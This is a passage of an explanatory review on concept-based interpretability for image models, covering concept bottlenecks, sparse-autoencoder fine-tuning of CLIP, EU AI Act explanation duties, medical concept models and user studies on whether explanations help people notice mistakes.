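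In another test, the researchers forced the weight on "has knees" to zero, as a developer might do because the model couldn't detect knees. Accuracy before correction rose, but the gain from correcting every concept shrank from about eight points to one or two. Someone choosing between the two versions by their accuracy before correction would pick the one that benefits less from correction.

The robots have at most a dozen concepts, whereas a CLIP-based bottleneck can have thousands, many with overlapping directions. Oikarinen and colleagues removed a concept only if its similarity to another exceeded 0.9. In the lemon example, "orange peel" could therefore remain on the list beside "orange skin", and if only one score were corrected, the other would still count toward "orange".

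The benchmark's second task is more favourable to bottlenecks. The model checks pictures of completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and passes boards it is unsure about to a person. When the models had to be 99 per cent accurate on the boards they handled, a standard CBM handled 80 per cent of all boards and an ordinary network handled 3 per cent. Verifying up to three concepts on each uncertain board raised the CBM's share to 84 per cent. The 27 concepts completely determine the answer and each has an unambiguous true value, which is rarely the case for photographs.

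### Fine-tuning CLIP through SAE features

A bottleneck restricts what the classifier can use without changing the encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses learned concepts to restrict the encoder during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled images improves its accuracy on similar images but often reduces it on images that differ from the training data, such as sketches and unusual renderings. The paper's method, SAE-FT, tries to prevent this by making the model reuse the concepts it already has.

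They first train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's image embeddings and freeze it. During fine-tuning, each image has an old embedding $x$ with code $c$ and a new embedding $x'$ with code $c'$. Two penalties join the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1\Big\lVert (x'-x) - \sum_j (c'_j - c_j)\,d_j\Big\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\lvert c'_j\rvert$$

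The first penalty requires the dictionary vectors $d_j$ to account for any change in the embedding. The second discourages any of the $p$ units from becoming active if it wasn't active before. Units that were already active can grow or shrink without penalty.

The table compares SAE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT (which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models), and a simple penalty on $\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$. The second column gives the average result on four altered versions of ImageNet, and the third gives the share of the original model's SAE features that stayed active.

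| Method | ImageNet | Altered versions | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 43% |
| Simple penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% |

SAE-FT gained five points on the altered images without losing accuracy on ordinary ones, but the simple penalty, which uses no concepts, matched it to within 0.1 points. The robustness evidently comes from keeping the embeddings close to where they were, and Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over such penalties is marginal. The clearest difference was on wildlife-camera photographs from new locations, where SAE-FT scored 38.1 (with a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs) and the simple penalty scored 34.7. The two methods tied on satellite images.

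The better argument for SAE-FT is that it lets us read how fine-tuning changed the model. The original CLIP misclassified an image of a pirate ship as a schooner, and the image's strongest SAE feature was one for schooners. After SAE-FT, the schooner feature was still active, but the pirate-ship feature was stronger and the model classified the image correctly. This comparison wasn't possible after ordinary fine-tuning, because the original SAE dictionary reconstructed the new embeddings worse than a vector of zeros would.

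Some of this readability follows from the method, because the same SAE both constrains training and measures how many features survive. A separately trained SAE would show whether the concepts themselves survived or only the original SAE's version of them. The finished classifier also uses the whole embedding, including the variation that the original SAE doesn't reconstruct, which is about a quarter of the total.

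## What a concept reading offers where decisions must be explained

"Transparency" covers at least four needs. Someone affected by a decision wants to know the reason for it. The system's operator has to notice when its output is wrong. An auditor wants to know whether the system treats some groups worse than others, and a developer who finds a fault needs to correct it. A list of concepts may meet one of these needs but not another, because different errors in the list matter for each.

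European law requires explanations for some decisions but does not specify a method for producing them. When a classifier bases its decisions on concept scores, its last step is easy to inspect, but the encoder that produces the scores is as opaque as before. User studies suggest that people like concept explanations, but there is little evidence that these help them catch mistakes.

### A flagged exam

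Take an invented example. A university uses webcam software to watch for cheating in online exams. The software embeds each picture with CLIP, computes three concept scores between 0 and 1, and flags the student if

$$2.0\,s_{\text{earphones}} + 1.5\,s_{\text{phone}} + 0.8\,s_{\text{second person}} > 1.9$$

One student wears a hearing aid, which CLIP mistakes for an earphone. Her scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, so her total is 2.11 and the software flags her. With an earphone score of zero, her total would have been 0.31.

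An explanation has to be faithful to the decision, including any mistake behind it. "Flagged for earphones" is a good explanation for the student, even though she wore none, because she can see what the decision depended on, point to her hearing aid and appeal. A plausible reason that the software didn't use would do her more harm. Suppose the classifier used the whole embedding and the concept list only described the picture. The list could include "earphones" while the classifier was responding to her dimly lit room. She would win her appeal, and the software would flag her again at the next exam.

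The invigilator who reviews the flags can also use the word "earphones", because they can see the error by looking at the picture. A score for "suspicious posture" would be harder to check, so a mistaken one would be easier to accept. The invigilator also needs a way to find students the software should have flagged but didn't, and explanations attached only to flags don't help with that.

An auditor wants to know whether the software flags students with hearing aids more often than others. The university hasn't recorded who wears one, so the auditor uses CLIP's score for "hearing aid" to identify them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students wear one, and that the software flags 30 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the rest. Using the score, the auditor correctly identifies 60 of the 100 wearers but also wrongly includes 90 of the other 900 students. If these errors are unrelated to the flags,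 the software will have flagged about 18 per cent of the auditor's group and 11 per cent of everyone else, so the auditor will measure a gap of 7 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

In practice, the errors are probably related to the flags, because if CLIP classifies a hearing aid as an earphone, the "hearing aid" score is likely to miss it. If all 30 flagged wearers are among the 40 whom the score missed, the figures become 6 per cent for the auditor's group and 13 per cent for the rest, and the bias appears reversed. Averaging over a dataset reduces random errors in the descriptions, but it can't remove an error that the audit shares with the system it examines.

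The developer has to work out whether the weight or the score is at fault. Here the weight on earphones is reasonable and the score is wrong. Setting the weight to zero would clear the student, but it would also let through most people who do wear earphones. Adding a "hearing aid" concept with a negative weight helps only if CLIP's scores distinguish the two objects. A developer who tested either repair on this one picture would think it had worked. Leakage makes testing harder still, because related scores may preserve the influence of the one the developer removed.

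### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system (here, the software company), from the deployer, who uses it (here, the university). Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and monitoring for cheating in exams.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", which doesn't obviously oblige a provider to build such features.

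The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the systems in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure.

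Neither article names a method of explanation. A university might try to satisfy Article 86 by telling the student that the software flagged her, that an invigilator watched the recording, and that the invigilator decided she had worn earphones. Giving that explanation wouldn't require anyone to interpret an embedding. However, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. If the invigilator simply accepted the flag, the student would need to know what the flag depended on to do so.

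An opinion piece from AlgoSoc predicts that the new right will have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains a similar one. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in which a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that giving the customer a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

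A concept bottleneck can produce counterfactual statements, such as "with no earphones, the total would have been 0.31". But this figure comes from changing the earphone score, not the photograph. Removing the earphones from the scene might also change the score for "phone", or might lower the earphone score only to 0.4 because the headrest looks similar. The stronger test is to change the picture and run the whole system again.

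This summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 13. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because they belong to products regulated under Annex I.

Article 86 lies outside the postponed part, so on its face it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. It is doubtful whether the student could rely on it yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, and the amended Act exempts systems that are already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

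Software that diagnoses from medical images usually counts as high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device, so Article 86 doesn't normally cover it. Article 13 does apply, but the 2026 regulation allows the Commission to limit the Article 13 duty where product law already gives equivalent protection.

The same amendment matters to the auditor because its new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The example shows why CLIP's concept scores may not be an adequate substitute for real records of who wears a hearing aid. A score that reveals a disability may well be sensitive data itself.

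### The encoder behind the scores

Bhalla and colleagues write that SpLiCE's word lists can replace CLIP embeddings "to ensure full transparency". The list then acts as a concept bottleneck, so nothing outside it can affect the decision.

If the classifier is linear, anyone can recompute its decision by hand, and anyone with the embedding and the vocabulary can repeat the search for words. The step from the photograph to the embedding remains opaque. In the CLIP model that Bhalla and colleagues used, an image encoder with nearly 90 million parameters performs this step. If the list gives the student a large weight on "earphones", neither the search nor the classifier shows what in the picture caused it.

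For one of Bhalla and colleagues' example photographs, the list included the text on a sign, which they take as evidence that CLIP prioritizes text over objects. A poster for a headphone shop on the student's wall could therefore put "earphones" on her list even if she isn't wearing any. The classifier's use of the word would be fully transparent, but nothing would show that the word came from the poster.

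In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for replacing opaque models with ones people can understand. She argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the black box and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, which makes it hard to trust either the explanation or the model. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as a criminal record.

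Rudin's first argument is a strong one against using SpLiCE to explain a classifier that works from the original embedding. In the replication by Peirone and colleagues, the rebuilt embeddings preserved only about half of CLIP's predictions on ImageNet. Her argument supports using the words in place of the embedding, but only for the last step. Her claim about accuracy doesn't easily apply here either, because a photograph has no ready-made features, and the same replication found that accuracy fell by 19 points.

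Such replacements face a difficulty that Zachary Lipton had already pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Linear models often depend on heavily engineered features, and when they do, they aren't clearly easier to interpret than a deep network. Concept scores are an extreme case, because a deep network produces them. The meaning of a score depends on that network, unlike the meaning of a criminal record entry such as "two previous convictions", although the scores' names make the two look alike.

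Others doubt that understanding the model should be the aim. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors were justified in prescribing aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how the drugs worked, because they had evidence of the effects. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) shares Rudin's distrust of explanations for individual decisions but recommends validating the model thoroughly instead.

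Validation can partly compensate for the parts of the encoder that nobody can read. The university could test the earphone score on a few hundred labelled pictures, including pictures of people with hearing aids, dim rooms and posters, and publish the error rate for each group. This works for "earphones" because people agree on what an earphone is and can see one in a picture. It wouldn't work for "suspicious posture", because a label wouldn't settle a dispute over whether someone's posture is suspicious. An opaque encoder is therefore much less of a problem when a person can check each concept against the photograph that was scored.

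Validation doesn't give the student a reason for her own flag, though. If she believes the flag is a mistake, a low average error rate doesn't show whether she is right. She also needs the list of scores and someone willing to look at the picture.

### Skin images and chest X-rays

In some medical applications, experts can judge the concepts. One example is MONET (Medical Concept Retriever), a dermatology model that Chanwoo Kim, Su-In Lee and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine*. It connects images of skin diseases to medical terms, according to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes MONET as a CLIP-style model trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks.

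MONET is attractive because it needs no concept labels, which are slow to make by hand. For the SkinCon dataset (2022), dermatologists labelled 3,230 photographs of skin disease with 48 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "ulcer". Kim and colleagues report that board-certified dermatologists verified MONET's annotations and that MONET was competitive with models trained on hand-labelled data.

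This is the right kind of expert check for the scores because it tests whether a concept is visible in the picture, which a dermatologist can judge. It can't show whether a diagnostic system used the concept, because dermatologists can't see that. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, a summary by MONET's developers, lists three uses: auditing data, auditing models and building interpretable models. A CLIP-style concept score is best suited to auditing data, because an auditor who sees an odd pattern in a set of images can open the images and check it.

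Chest X-rays provide a more ambitious case. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, introduced SAE-Rad, which uses a sparse autoencoder to write radiology reports. They start from a frozen encoder for X-rays that summarises each image as one vector, $z$. Each SAE unit then answers two questions about that vector, whether its feature is present and how strongly:

$$h_j = \mathbb{1}\big[w_j^{\text{gate}}\cdot z + b_j^{\text{gate}} > 0\big]\;\max\big(0,\; w_j^{\text{mag}}\cdot z + b_j^{\text{mag}}\big)$$

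The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The penalty that keeps the code sparse applies only to the first question, so, unlike the lasso, it doesn't directly shrink the strengths.

To name a feature, Abdulaal and colleagues find the X-rays that activate it most and collect the reports that radiologists wrote about them. A language model then describes what the reports have in common. For a new X-ray, the system selects the features that activate above a threshold and passes their descriptions to a language model, which turns them into the "findings" section of a report. Neither the encoder nor the language model needs further training.

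Abdulaal and colleagues want reports that are verifiably faithful to what the image encoder detected, whereas fine-tuned vision–language models may report things it never detected. Their design makes it possible to trace a sentence back to a feature. But a language model names the feature from patients' reports, and a patient's findings tend to occur together. Suppose a feature responds to chest drains. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so most of the reports will mention a collapsed lung, and the language model may name the feature after it. If it does, the system would report a collapsed lung even when the lung has recovered and only the drain remains, and the sentence would trace back to a feature that correctly detected the drain but had the wrong name.

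On MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports, Abdulaal and colleagues found SAE-Rad competitive with leading systems on radiology-specific measures, though it took much less computation to train. They also describe its reports as closely aligned with expert interpretations. Because these results concern the reports, finding an error like the one with the drain would require a radiologist to compare the feature's name with X-rays that show a drain and no collapse, and others that show a collapse and no drain.

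Some later work relies less on experts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) scored its concepts without human annotators, using organ labels from the scans' metadata and descriptions written by a vision-language model. Its text search could find the right body part and type of scan, but finer details such as the patient's demographics, which a bias auditor would need, remain an open problem. *MedConcept* (2026) gives its SAE as many units as there are terms in a medical dictionary and names each unit after the term with the most similar text embedding, so even a unit that responds to a scanner artefact gets a medical name. Most SAE features can also change from one training run to the next, so a hospital that had experts check the names would need them to check again after retraining.

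### Whether concepts help people notice mistakes

*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a paper on diagnosing skin lesions, cites research in which people generally preferred concept explanations to heat maps or example images. That research, like the user study of SpLiCE, measures what people think of an explanation, and people can prefer an explanation that misleads them.

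In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested how well people could identify which attributes a classifier uses, as an auditor must. They generated pictures of made-up animals and trained a classifier that relied on certain attributes, so they knew the correct answer. Of the 240 participants, some saw concept explanations, and others saw only example images arranged by the classifier's output. The group that saw only the examples did better. The concepts came from the network itself and had no names, so named concepts might help more.

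Named concepts and visible weights don't guarantee better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Its inputs were easy to understand, such as the number of bathrooms. People who saw a model with few inputs and visible weights were better at predicting what it would do. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A list of 30 concepts with their weights could easily have the same effect on an invigilator.

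The most relevant medical study is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024). They asked 116 dermatologists to judge images of moles and melanomas, first alone, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and finally with an added explanation that named the features dermatologists look for. The system was a classifier trained on experts' annotations, not a CLIP-style model. Balanced accuracy, which gives both diagnoses equal weight, rose from about 66 per cent to 72 with the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanations raised it to 73, which was not a significant gain, but significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system.

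More trust is useful only if people place it in the system's correct answers, and even a rise in overall accuracy wouldn't show that they do. In another invented example, a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a doctor overrules it in 6 of the 10 cases where it is wrong and 9 of the 90 where it is right, so she makes 87 correct diagnoses. With explanations, she trusts it more and overrules it in 4 of the wrong cases and 3 of the right ones. She now makes 91 correct diagnoses, which is better for her patients on average, but she is a weaker safeguard because she catches a third fewer of the system's mistakes. A study of human oversight therefore has to report separately how often people overrule the system when it is wrong and when it is right.
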